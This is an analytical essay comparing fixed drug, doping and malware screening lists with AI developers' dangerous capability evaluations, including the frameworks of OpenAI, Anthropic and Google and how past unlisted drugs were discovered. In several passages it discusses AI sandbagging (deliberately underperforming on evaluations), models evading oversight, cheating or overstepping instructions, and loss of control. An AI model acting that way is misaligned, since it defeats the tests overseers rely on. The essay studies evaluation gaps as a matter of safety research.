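# Designer Drugs, Fixed Screening Panels and the Limits of Dangerous Capability Evaluations

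## What drug panels, doping tests, virus scanners and AI evaluations have in common

A fixed panel tests only for a list of items decided in advance, and the most familiar example is probably the drug screen in a hospital emergency department. *Non-fatal overdose with a new synthetic opioid* (Stangeland, Lunde and colleagues, 2024) describes a young man in Norway who stopped breathing after using a nasal spray he had bought as an opioid, and who woke up when the ambulance crew gave him naloxone, which reverses the effects of opioids. His hospital drug screen was negative, and a more specific analysis found only the naloxone. Only a search against a catalogue of thousands of substances, which took a couple of weeks, identified a highly potent synthetic opioid that nobody had detected in Norway before.

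He had taken a new psychoactive substance (NPS), a drug sold for its effect on the mind that was not under international control when it appeared. Many NPS are analogs, substances close in chemical structure or effect to a known one, and new ones tend to arrive when governments ban the old. According to Stangeland and colleagues, the family of opioids in this case entered the market after China tightened its rules on another family. People who design drug panels therefore work from the drugs of the recent past. Doping laboratories have the same problem with new performance-enhancing drugs, and antivirus companies have it with new malicious programs. AI developers have it too when they run dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether an AI model can do something that could enable severe harm, because they decide beforehand which abilities to test for. The older fields have had decades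 to learn what their lists missed. The question is what their record suggests for AI evaluation, which has had only a few years.

### The two steps of a drug test

Drug testing usually begins with an immunoassay, a quick test in which antibodies made for one substance bind to it in a sample. In a common design, the reagent contains the antibodies and a labelled copy of the drug. Any drug in the patient's urine competes with the copy for the antibodies, and the instrument measures how much of the copy has been displaced. A hospital panel is a set of such tests. *An Emerging Synthetic Opioid in the Drug Supply* (Kusko, Liss and colleagues, 2026) reports a recent American overdose case in which the panel had ten tests, four of them for opioids. Emergency departments rely on immunoassays because more exact methods cost more, need specialised staff and seldom give a result while doctors are still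 treating the patient, as *Residents' Knowledge regarding Recreational Drug Screening Immunoassays at a Swiss Hospital Group* explains.

Each test has a cutoff, a concentration below which the laboratory reports the sample as negative even if it contains some of the drug. The cutoff keeps traces and background noise from counting as positives.

Antibodies recognise a molecule by its shape, so they also bind to other molecules that are similar enough. Cross-reactivity is the degree to which a test made for one substance also responds to others. Laboratories calculate it by dividing the lowest concentration of the intended substance that triggers the test by the lowest concentration of the other substance that does, and express the result as a percentage. Zschiesche, Nadler and colleagues (2026), in *Mislabeling of an online “alprazolam triazolobenzophenone” pill leads to severe intoxication*,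 report that a test used in Freiburg to detect benzodiazepines, a family of sedatives, has a cutoff of 50 nanograms per millilitre and a cross-reactivity of 121 percent with midazolam, a sedative used in hospitals. About 41 nanograms of midazolam per millilitre would therefore trigger the test, while a substance with 1 percent cross-reactivity would have to reach 5,000. A panel therefore always detects somewhat more than the drugs on its list, but how much more depends on the antibody, not on anyone's judgement of which drugs are dangerous.

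Cross-reactivity also produces false positives. *Differentiation of Therapeutic and Illicit Drug Use via Metabolite Profiling* mentions an antidepressant and a common decongestant among the medicines that can trigger an amphetamine test. Laboratories therefore run a second test on positive samples. They separate the sample's components by chromatography and pass them through a mass spectrometer, which measures the mass of the molecules and their fragments. A chemist then compares the result with that of a pure reference sample. The second test commonly has its own cutoff. For amphetamines, US federal testing programmes screen at 500 nanograms per millilitre and confirm at 250.

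Laboratories normally send only positive samples on for confirmation. This second step removes false positives but does little about false negatives, the hazards that a test misses, because a sample that screened negative goes no further unless somebody asks. Because his screen was negative, the Norwegian patient had already left the hospital when his doctors decided to keep looking.

A laboratory that uses a mass spectrometer may still depend on a list. In targeted analysis it looks only for named substances, while in untargeted analysis it records everything measurable and then tries to identify it. Magny, Schiestel and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of the Metabolic Profiles Associated with Protonitazene and Protonitazepyne*, used both methods on the same type of instrument. Their routine targeted search used a list of about 1,500 compounds, and their untargeted search examined whichever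 signals were strongest at each moment. A laboratory can also record everything and still search the recording with a list. Kara Lynch, whose hospital laboratory in San Francisco works this way, described three ways of reading such data at a conference session reported by Aquino (2020). Her staff first check for about 350 compounds for which they have pure standards. If a doctor can supply the name or formula of a suspected drug, they search for that too, even if they have no standard for it. They try to avoid a fully untargeted reading, because the software may return a thousand masses with a thousand candidate formulas, and somebody then has to work out which of them, if any, poisoned the patient.

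The Norwegian search falls somewhere in the middle. It was much broader than the hospital's routine tests, but it still relied on a catalogue, and the doctors knew from a European warning that opioids of this family were circulating.

### Sport, malware and AI models

In sport, the World Anti-Doping Agency publishes a Prohibited List and revises it at least once a year. It can generally add a substance that meets two of three criteria: it can improve performance, it endangers the athlete's health, or its use violates the spirit of sport. Some entries apply at all times and others only during competition. Accredited laboratories screen urine or blood, mostly by mass spectrometry, and confirm any findings. Each sample fills two bottles, so the laboratory can test the second if the athlete disputes the result from the first. Any confirmed amount of most listed substances breaks the rules, but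 for a few, such as certain asthma medicines allowed in limited doses, the concentration must exceed a set limit. Many entries also ban substances of similar structure or effect, so an athlete can break the rules with a substance that no laboratory yet has a test for.

A signature is a stored pattern that antivirus software uses to recognise a known malicious program. An analyst obtains a copy of the program, finds something in it that harmless software does not contain, and turns that into a pattern, which the antivirus company sends to its customers' computers. The scanner then blocks or isolates any file that matches. The strictest type of signature is a fingerprint computed from the whole file, which matches only exact copies. Analysts can also write a looser pattern based on code shared by a family of programs, which will catch some relatives they have never seen. The looser the pattern,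 however, the greater the risk of flagging a legitimate program. Analysts need a specimen before they can write either type of signature, which is one reason antivirus companies long ago added other methods.

A dangerous capability evaluation starts from a threat scenario, an account of how a particular kind of person or group might cause a particular harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), defines a capability as dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. An impressive skill doesn't meet that definition by itself, so evaluators have to ask who is using the model, what that person could already do without it, and which obstacle the model removes.

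The following steps come from *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of members' practices by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. Suppose experts believe that novices who want to make a biological weapon fail mainly because they lack laboratory skill. Testing the model on the real task would be illegal and dangerous, so the evaluators build a proxy task, such as a set of questions about what has gone wrong in a harmless laboratory procedure. They then try to get the model to perform as well as it can, which is called elicitation. They vary the instructions, supply tools, allow more time for reasoning, and often use a version of the model with reduced safety restrictions, because an ordinary version may refuse to answer, which would leave its ability unmeasured. Finally, they compare the score with a capability threshold, a level of ability, set in advance,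 at which the developer commits to stronger safeguards. The performance of human experts is often the benchmark. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer adds the safeguards or tests further; otherwise the model can go ahead without them.

AI evaluation also has something like the two steps of the drug test. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers use cheap automated benchmarks to compare a new model with earlier ones, and reserve expensive work, such as trials where novices attempt a task with and without the model, for models that seem close to a threshold. Developers typically skip the dangerous capability evaluations for a model they expect to stay well below the leading ones on general benchmarks. This is a sensible way to save money, but it means that a low score on the cheap test ends the inquiry, as a negative immunoassay does in a hospital.

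### The shared structure

All four fields use a list, a measurement that may cover somewhat more than the list, and a rule that turns the measurement into a decision.

| Field | List | Measurement | Reach beyond the list | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital drug screen | Drugs and drug classes on the panel | Antibody binding, then mass spectrometry | Cross-reactivity with similar substances | Positive at or above the cutoff |
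| Doping control | Prohibited List | Mostly mass spectrometry | Clauses on similar structure or effect | Violation at any confirmed amount, or above a set concentration |
| Antivirus software | Signatures of known programs | Comparison of files with stored patterns | Loose patterns that match relatives | Block or isolate on a match |
| Dangerous capability evaluation | Abilities drawn from threat scenarios | Scores on proxy tasks | Skills that tend to rise together | Stronger safeguards at the threshold |

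The entries in the fourth column are of different kinds. In sport, the rule extends beyond the listed substances, whether or not the laboratory can detect the others. For AI models, coverage beyond the list depends on statistical inference. The Frontier Model Forum recommends benchmarks of general ability partly because scores on them correlate with performance in specialised fields, so a developer can infer something about abilities it has not tested individually. It adds that experts may find that models with similar results on the general tests differ in some narrow field that matters for risk. The inference covers an unlisted ability only if that ability rises along with the tested ones.

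How much this matters depends on coverage, the share of real hazards that a set of tests can detect at all. Multiplying coverage by the tests' accuracy on the items they cover gives the share of all hazards they catch. Suppose a panel flags 95 of every 100 patients who have taken a drug it covers, in a town where a third of poisoned patients have taken something it does not cover. Coverage is two thirds, so the panel finds about 63 of every 100 poisoned patients. A manufacturer can measure the 95% rate in the laboratory with samples of known drugs, but nobody can work out coverage from the panel's own results, because patients who took an uncovered drug are counted among the negatives.

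### Why a negative result can mislead

*Patterns of Detecting Substances of Abuse in a Large Series of Patients*, a paper from a hospital laboratory on Gran Canaria, states that a negative result means the substance was either absent or present below the kit's threshold. This holds only for substances on the panel, and only if the test worked. A negative result can therefore mislead in three ways, each of which calls for a different remedy.

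A test can miss something because it isn't on the list of things to check for. *Is urinary toxicology rapid screening a useful first-line diagnostic tool* (Malni, Zupin and colleagues, 2026), which collects reports of poisoned children, describes a girl of nineteen months who arrived in a coma and had a negative screen. The cause was a parent's opioid patch stuck to her skin. The screen did not cover synthetic opioids, so running it more carefully would not have helped. An AI evaluation can likewise miss an ability that no threat scenario mentions. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that evaluators may pick the wrong obstacle to test, in which case a model that fails their test could still help an attacker in some way that nobody evaluated.

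An item can also be on the list but fall below the cutoff. A cutoff depends on an assumption about how much of a substance matters, which can fail when potency changes. Zschiesche and colleagues describe a patient who fell into a deep coma after taking a single tablet that a website had sold him as a precursor of a sedative. The tablet contained a potent opioid. Six hours later his urine held roughly 5 nanograms of the opioid per millilitre, but the laboratory's opiate test, calibrated with morphine, has a cutoff of 25. The test did not respond to the drug, and even an antibody that bound it as strongly as it binds morphine would have registered only a fifth of the cutoff, so two of the reasons applied to the same sample. AI developers who use expert performance as the threshold make a similar assumption, that a model adds no unacceptable risk if it leaves a novice well short of an expert.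 The Frontier Model Forum states this assumption openly and points out that two models which each fall short might succeed if an attacker combined them.

Finally, a test may miss an item that is on its list and present in quantity. Tests for benzodiazepines are prone to this. One cause is that the body attaches another molecule to much of the drug, and the test's antibodies bind the altered form poorly. Aquino reports that the toxicologist Amitava Dasgupta and his colleagues examined 31 urine specimens from patients taking these drugs. Mass spectrometry put all 31 above the cutoff of 200 nanograms per millilitre, but the immunoassay missed 11 of them, even though the researchers had treated the specimens to undo the alteration. Aquino also describes a woman who had taken twelve tablets of a benzodiazepine and whose urine screened negative twice, fourteen hours apart, at the same cutoff. Mass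 spectrometry then found more than 20,000 nanograms per millilitre. Dasgupta attributed the negative results to so much of the drug swamping the antibodies that the reaction no longer gave a proper reading. He knew of no other such case with a molecule this small.

Failures of this sort have further causes in AI evaluations because a model, unlike a urine sample, has to perform a task. It may do badly because it refuses, because the evaluators worded the task poorly or left out a tool, or because it deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that abilities out of reach at a model's release can become accessible months later as users improve their prompts and tools, and it suggests that developers treat a result as valid for a limited time.

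A negative result looks the same whether the model was holding back or no task tested the ability. Adding tasks doesn't solve the first problem, nor does better elicitation on the existing tasks solve the second. The Norwegian doctors distrusted their negative result because they had other evidence: the patient had stopped breathing, said he had taken an opioid, and woke up when given the antidote.

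## What AI developers' lists of dangerous capabilities cover

The leading AI developers publish lists of the dangerous capabilities they test for, along with the thresholds they have chosen, in documents with names like "safety framework" or "scaling policy". Outsiders can therefore check for at least one possible cause of a misleading negative result, a hazard missing from the list. Developers usually devote much less space to explaining how they arrived at their lists.

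### The lists at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three Tracked Categories, which OpenAI measures for every release the framework covers: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. A model that reaches the High threshold in any of these needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021. It is Critical if, among other things, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. The framework also lists five Research Categories, which OpenAI studies but has not set thresholds for: acting for long periods without human direction, replicating and surviving independently,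 sandbagging, undermining safeguards, and helping to create nuclear or radiological threats.

That version dates from April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was working on a new one.

OpenAI also has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is meant to satisfy a California law on frontier AI and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It names four risks: cyber offense, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) attacks or accidents, harmful manipulation such as election interference, and loss of control over a model. Its threshold for severe harm is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. This is much lower than the threshold in the Preparedness Framework, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions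 of dollars of damage.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses one if it significantly helps people with basic technical training produce known kinds of weapons, and the other if it can replace the rare experts who could develop new kinds. Another threshold applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic results. The last applies to AI that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks or nuclear weapons, although Anthropic says the policy isn't comprehensive and that separate documents deal with some legal requirements. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the newest version on 2 December.

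Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers CBRN, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a combined domain of machine learning research and misalignment, the risk that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. Google defines five Critical Capability Levels, each the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a foreseeable way. Two lower Tracked Capability Levels cover significant but not severe harm. One concerns stealth and situational awareness, a model's ability to evade basic oversight and work out the circumstances it is running in. Version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, was still the newest edition in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026).

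| Capability or risk | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tracked Category | Risk tiers | Two thresholds | Critical and tracked levels |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research Category | Named, but absent from the higher tiers | None | Within the CBRN levels |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked Category | Risk tiers | None | Critical level |
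| Automated AI research | Tracked Category | Part of loss of control | Threshold | Two critical levels |
| Misaligned models, loss of control | Several Research Categories | Mostly exploratory tiers | Threshold | Tracked level |
| Harmful manipulation | None | Named, without tiers | None | Exploratory critical level |

Some of these headings cover more than the tests do. Because biological threats are potentially more severe than chemical ones, OpenAI prioritizes biological evaluations and uses them as the indicator for the whole category. A model that became unusually good only at chemistry might therefore stay below the threshold. In the document for regulators, the CBRN heading includes nuclear weapons, but the two higher tiers describe only biological and chemical threats. OpenAI explains that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. A reader who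 saw only the headings would overestimate the coverage, just as a patient might assume that "opioids" on a hospital panel meant all opioids.

### Listing only what someone can measure

OpenAI makes a capability a Tracked Category only if it meets five criteria. The capability must be plausible, meaning that OpenAI can identify a causal path from it to severe harm, and measurable, meaning that OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm. The harm must be severe. It must also be net new, meaning that nobody could cause it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of about 2021. Finally, the harm must be instantaneous or irremediable, which rules out harms that develop slowly enough for society to correct them.

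Unlike the other four criteria, measurability depends on the state of testing rather than on the danger itself. A capability could therefore meet the other four and still stay off the tracked list because nobody has a test for it. The rule is understandable, since a threshold that nobody can test for will not reliably trigger anything. OpenAI also softens it by undertaking to develop evaluations for the Research Categories, which it may later move to the tracked list. Awkwardly, though, sandbagging, which would invalidate the tests for every tracked capability, is itself only a Research Category. OpenAI proposes to find elicitation methods that overcome sandbagging or, failing that, to assume a conservative upper bound on what the model can do.

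A list can also include capabilities that are hard to test for. Sports bodies can ban a drug before there is a test for it, and Anthropic has similarly set a threshold for automated research that it can barely measure. Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. For example, if computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July, when it conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

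The difficulty was already apparent in February, when Anthropic said that its latest model did not cross the policy's earlier version of the threshold, but that ruling this out called for assessments "more subjective than we would like". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that by November Anthropic had declared the threshold met because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than anything it had observed in current ones. A day before that declaration, it had reported that its newest released model did not appear to meet the threshold, so a rule that depended on testing that model would have given a negative result. A developer can evidently list a capability without a reliable test for it if it is willing to rely on judgement, but outsiders then have much less to check.

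Ease of measurement still influences what Anthropic tests. The same threshold mentions energy, robotics and weapons development as fields where rapid automated research could threaten international security. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research, partly because it is easier to assess than the others. It adds that faster AI research could by itself bring on the other threats very quickly. That is a reason to start with AI research, but testing it does not measure how capable a model is in robotics.

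### What developers have added and removed

All three companies once listed autonomy, the ability of a model to act or spread by itself, and all three have since demoted it or dropped it as a separate heading. Anthropic explains in its October 2024 change log that it adopted its original threshold to have some limit in place while it worked out what the threats were. It then concluded that autonomy at that level did not call for stronger safeguards, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint that would prompt more testing. OpenAI split its model autonomy category in 2025. It kept self-improvement on the tracked list as a distinct and potentially irremediable risk, and moved the rest to Research Categories because the threat models were not yet mature. Google's current framework has no autonomy domain, but the first edition, from May 2024, had one according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier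 Safety Framework Version 1.0*, a summary in an archive of AI policy documents.

Over the same period, all three lists came to include automated AI research. Anthropic added it in October 2024, reasoning that it could produce rapid and unpredictable advances that outpace the company's ability to evaluate them. The item is unusual because its main danger is how quickly it might lead to dangers that aren't on the lists.

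Google added harmful manipulation more recently, in September 2025. *DeepMind Expands Frontier Safety Framework with New AI Risk Domains* called this the most significant change in that edition. Google describes its threshold as exploratory but still tests for manipulation, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about fifteen pages to the subject. OpenAI has set no tiers for manipulation and thinks that monitoring after release may address many of these risks better than evaluations beforehand. The two companies agree that manipulation belongs on a list but disagree about whether to test for it before release. Neither is obviously wrong, because a test can exist without tracking the real harm closely, and Google itself calls the research nascent. The disagreement suggests that whether a risk counts as "measurable" depends partly on how good a test a developer requires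 before using it.

Developers explain some of these changes but not others. Anthropic gives reasons for many of its changes in its change log, but the entry for the comprehensive rewrite of February 2026 only links to a separate post. The log also has no explanation for why the weapons thresholds in the current policy cover only chemical and biological weapons, when a threshold added in March 2025 covered CBRN as a whole. Google records that it merged misalignment with machine learning research but does not give a reason. A reviewer at GovAI, a research organisation, guesses in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the two have similar threat models and call for similar safeguards. The reviewer welcomes the new lower thresholds but finds it unclear which evaluations would show that a model had reached the one for stealth. The reviewer also thinks Google could better justify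 its choice of levels in general.

### Commitments to look for unlisted dangers

The most detailed comparison of these documents comes from SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI developers' risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on each of 65 weighted criteria. For each score, they gave supporting quotations, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement. They adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governing the whole process.

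Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%. The median score for identifying risks was 16%, and most companies scored near zero on commitments to find previously unknown risks. Stelling and colleagues observe that the frameworks concentrate on predefined categories and do not define a process for detecting emerging threats.

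The overall percentages are hard to interpret. They depend on a standard taken from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study, and a young industry is bound to compare poorly with aviation, as noted in the study. These problems affect the finding on unknown risks less, because a reader can check whether a framework describes a procedure for finding unlisted dangers without accepting the weights or the comparison with aviation.

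The study appeared before Anthropic's rewrite and Google's latest edition, so its findings may not apply to them. Google now says that it considers a wide range of risks, drawing on internal risk taxonomies, its own experts and outside research, and that it continues to assess whether other domains might produce significant or severe harm. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months that explains, among other things, how it decides which catastrophic risks to assess. These reports must cover at least the listed threats and may cover others. Anthropic also plans systematic assessments of its models' behaviour, which could reveal something unexpected, though their purpose is to check alignment.

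These passages leave room for longer lists, but none commits the company to an open-ended search for unlisted capabilities. They do not specify who would conduct such a search, which models it would cover, how long it would last, or what would happen if it found something. Google still deems a model acceptable for further development and deployment if it reaches none of the listed levels, reasoning that such a model should not have the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to significant or severe harm. That follows only if the levels cover all the important ways a model could contribute to such harm. Google monitors its models after release and may revise its assessment based on what it learns, but by then the models are in use.

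The European Code of Practice combines both approaches by specifying risks that every signatory must assess and requiring signatories to look for others. Specifying risks has had a visible effect, since OpenAI names harmful manipulation in the document it wrote for regulators but in neither list of its own framework. Regulators can therefore add a risk to a developer's list that the developer's own criteria left out. But they can't supply the test for it, and manipulation is still the only risk without tiers in OpenAI's document for regulators.

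### The case for fixed lists

Fixed lists have some advantages over open-ended searching. If a developer promises to look for anything dangerous, it is very hard to show that it has broken the promise, because nobody can say beforehand what keeping it would involve. A promise to find out whether a model can help novices make a known biological weapon is more definite. Experts can criticise the test, and the developer can run it on successive models, compare the results, and prepare safeguards for that threat before a model is capable enough to need them.

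OpenAI, for example, had set its Critical threshold for cybersecurity by April 2025. On 1 September 2026, after additional evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to meet it, because with suitable tools and access it could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI had already committed in writing to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. An open-ended search might have revealed the same ability, but no consequence would have been agreed in advance, and OpenAI would have had to decide how much the ability mattered with a finished model waiting for release.

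Specific commitments also make failures visible. After the first year of its policy, Anthropic reported that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late and that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques. It judged the risk minimal in each case. The lapses were identifiable because the policy had set an interval and a standard. Failures may also have legal consequences. Stelling and colleagues note that California's law allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation remains unclear. A vague promise would presumably be even harder to enforce.

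Anyone can also see how the commitments themselves have changed by comparing the two versions of Anthropic's policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In the current policy, Anthropic separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and argues that a company which paused alone might leave the least careful developers to set the pace.

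Anthropic found that testing every three months, as its first policy required, left its teams too little time for more comprehensive work and better methods. It also stopped specifying its evaluations in advance, because it thought predefined tests might miss emerging risks or be more cautious than the real threshold warranted. It committed instead to arguing that each model was sufficiently far from the thresholds. This is a reason to avoid fixing the tests more than a reason to avoid fixing the list, since Anthropic kept its thresholds and gave itself freedom in how to assess them.

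A company could keep its thresholds, and all the benefits of having a list, while also promising to search for unlisted capabilities with a minimum budget and publish the findings. Outsiders could check whether it had kept that promise, but not whether the search had found everything.

### From written commitments to practice

All of this evidence concerns what companies have written. Stelling and colleagues caution that documented commitments may not reflect actual practice, and that their study assessed whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks, but OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained, a disagreement that the text of the Preparedness Framework cannot settle.

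A company may also do more than its policy promises. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, but Anthropic may still test for cyber abilities. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon includes independent external testing and an assessment of whether the model cheats or oversteps its instructions, although the framework has no threshold for either behavior. The near-zero scores for finding unknown risks therefore mean that most companies had not promised to search for such risks, but they don't measure how much searching the companies did.

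Outside access could narrow that gap. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would begin evaluating its work from inside the company. The stated subjects are alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so even these assessments may reveal little about capabilities that nobody has listed.

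## How unlisted drugs, steroids and malware first came to light

Nobody can tell what a framework's list has missed just by reading the framework. Drug laboratories, sports testers and antivirus companies have had longer to find out what theirs missed, and for some of those misses, dated records show who noticed, what the routine test had reported and how long the correction took. In most of these cases, the first clue came from outside the testing programme.

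### A steroid that arrived by courier

On 5 June 2003 an anonymous caller told the US Anti-Doping Agency (USADA) that Victor Conte of the Bay Area Laboratory Co-Operative (BALCO) was giving athletes a steroid that tests could not detect. Catlin, Fitch and Ljungqvist (2008), in *Medicine and science in the fight against doping in sport*, describe BALCO as an American company that posed as a supplier of food supplements while it distributed performance-enhancing drugs. A syringe of unknown liquid reached USADA by overnight delivery the next day. USADA sent part of the liquid to Don Catlin's accredited laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). In the week of 16 June the laboratory found a steroid nobody had identified before and called it Compound X. By mid-July it had worked out the steroid's structure and named the drug tetrahydrogestrinone (THG).

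Laboratories still needed a urine test for THG after it was identified in the syringe. None had a pure sample to compare with, so USADA asked an Australian laboratory to make one. It also asked a chemist at the University of Minnesota to check the structure independently, and sent some THG to a primate research centre, which could give the drug to an animal. On 23 September, 109 days after the syringe arrived, UCLA reported that five athletes had tested positive. In late October, about twenty weeks after the syringe's arrival, USADA and UCLA supplied the reference material and the method to all the other accredited laboratories.

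Routine testing had cleared these athletes. That October, USADA acknowledged that normal laboratory tests would not have detected the steroid. Some of the positive samples came from the national track and field championships of 19 to 21 June, when UCLA already had the syringe but could not yet find the drug in urine. *Head of UCLA lab discovers previously untraceable steroid*, in the university's student newspaper, the Daily Bruin, reports that the laboratory later caught those athletes by running the new test on hundreds of old samples. The ban did not need updating because sport's rules already covered substances similar to the listed steroids.

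USADA's timeline begins with the telephone call, so it measures only the speed of the response. Athletes had been using THG undetected before then, possibly for much longer than the twenty weeks.

The tip also exposed people whom no urine test had caught. USADA took the information to the Department of Justice, and federal prosecutors brought indictments in February 2004. That May, the sprinter Kelli White accepted a two-year suspension in what USADA describes as the affair's first "non-analytical positive", a doping case built on evidence other than a laboratory result. An arbitration panel later found that another runner, Michelle Collins, had taken THG along with other drugs. She is not among the five athletes USADA's timeline names as having tested positive for THG, so the laboratory found only some of the users even with the right test and the stored samples.

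All the accredited laboratories afterwards changed their screening method to one suited to THG. Catlin and colleagues wrote in 2008 that none of them had found THG again. The new method was also more sensitive to several older steroids that were already on the list, and laboratories reported a wave of positives for some of them, which exposed a weakness in the earlier testing.

### The designer steroids before and after THG

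THG was the second designer steroid the UCLA laboratory identified in two years. The first was norbolethone, a medicine that the drug industry had abandoned long before, and the laboratory found it without an informant. In 2002, according to Catlin and colleagues, testers noticed that one athlete's natural steroid levels were suppressed, which is a sign that someone is taking a steroid. Routine tests did not look for norbolethone, and the laboratory identified it only after much more work, by matching the urine with a reference sample from the archives of the drug company Wyeth. Of all these cases, norbolethone comes closest to a discovery by routine testing, but it still depended on staff who pursued an odd result when they could have passed the sample as negative.

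Informants again brought the next steroid, madol, to light. Fox News' *Scientists Uncover Detection-Proof Steroid* reports that Canadian customs officers had seized material at the US border, and that an anonymous e-mail alerted the World Anti-Doping Agency to it in June 2004. The Montreal doping laboratory helped identify the drug that summer. In *Another designer steroid*, Sekera, Ahrens and colleagues (2005) describe how they identified madol at UCLA in an oily product that had reached their laboratory with a claim that it contained a steroid that routine screening did not cover.

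It isn't clear that existing tests missed madol. The Montreal laboratory rechecked thousands of urine samples and found no sign of it. Its director, Christiane Ayotte, thought the tests would probably have picked it up, because it contained markers of steroids they could already detect. If she was right, the makers had overestimated how well it would evade testing. A test may detect a substance that isn't on its list, as happens with cross-reactivity in immunoassays, and a case history that starts with an informant will not always show whether it did.

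Both THG and madol came to light through tips. Fox News identifies the THG informant as Trevor Graham, a track coach, while the agency never managed to trace the person who sent the e-mail about madol. A testing programme can make it easier to give tips, and USADA says it encourages confidential ones, but a programme cannot control when they arrive.

### Thirty-three people on one block

Poisonings can come to light without an informant if enough people fall ill together. On the morning of 12 July 2016, ambulance crews in the Bedford–Stuyvesant area of Brooklyn found people groaning and moving slowly and mechanically. Bystanders compared them to zombies. In *Zombie Outbreak Caused by Synthetic Cannabinoid*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Adams, Banister and colleagues (2016) report that 33 people were affected, of whom 18 went to hospital.

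One patient was a 28-year-old man with a blank stare. The hospital screened his urine for nine drugs or drug classes and his blood for alcohol, and found nothing abnormal. The other seven patients treated there also had normal routine laboratory results. The man's lethargy was gone about nine hours after he arrived, and the hospital discharged him.

The scale of the outbreak and the news coverage brought in the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and the Department of Homeland Security. The agencies collaborated successfully, as Adams and colleagues report, but the work seems to have begun less smoothly than they suggest. Roy Gerona, the toxicologist at the University of California, San Francisco, who led the analysis, told CNN (2016) that he had first asked the police, the emergency services and several hospitals for samples, and all of them refused. He then called a friend at the DEA.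 His laboratory received blood and urine from eight patients, along with a packet of the herbal product one patient had smoked.

Gerona's laboratory ran the samples through a high-resolution mass spectrometer and searched the data for 187 synthetic cannabinoids and their breakdown products, then widened the search to 589. Synthetic cannabinoids are manufactured drugs that act on the same brain receptors as cannabis. The packet contained one called AMB-FUBINACA. The patients' samples no longer contained the drug itself, but all eight patients had its breakdown product in their blood. The laboratory identified the drug 17 days after the outbreak.

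AMB-FUBINACA was unlisted only in some places. Louisiana officials had found it in a product in July 2014 and banned it immediately, two years before the Brooklyn outbreak. By contrast, no doping laboratory had a record of THG when the syringe arrived at UCLA. Brooklyn's doctors needed authorities in another state to tell them about AMB-FUBINACA, or at least a quick way to send samples to a laboratory that already had it on record. Many supposedly new hazards may also be known somewhere already, and finding them takes good communication more than original chemistry.

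The article does not report that any hospital changed its panel afterwards. The drug also stayed on the market after it was identified. *Characterisation of AMB-FUBINACA metabolism and CB1-mediated activity of its acid metabolite* links it to at least 64 later deaths, after the Brooklyn cases had been made public, in Auckland, New Zealand, between 2017 and 2019.

A more recent outbreak suggests that the 17 days could have been shortened. On 10 July 2025, 35 people in the Penn North area of Baltimore survived overdoses, according to the Maryland Department of Health (2025). Local services that hand out clean syringes sent samples to the state's drug-checking programme the same day. CBS News' *New illicit drug containing fentanyl and powerful sedative* reports that a week later, scientists at the National Institute of Standards and Technology announced that the mixture contained N-methylclonazepam,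 a sedative they had not seen before in street drugs. Baltimore had a standing arrangement for getting samples to a laboratory, whereas Gerona had to improvise one. That probably explains some of the difference, though two outbreaks involving different drugs are not enough to be sure.

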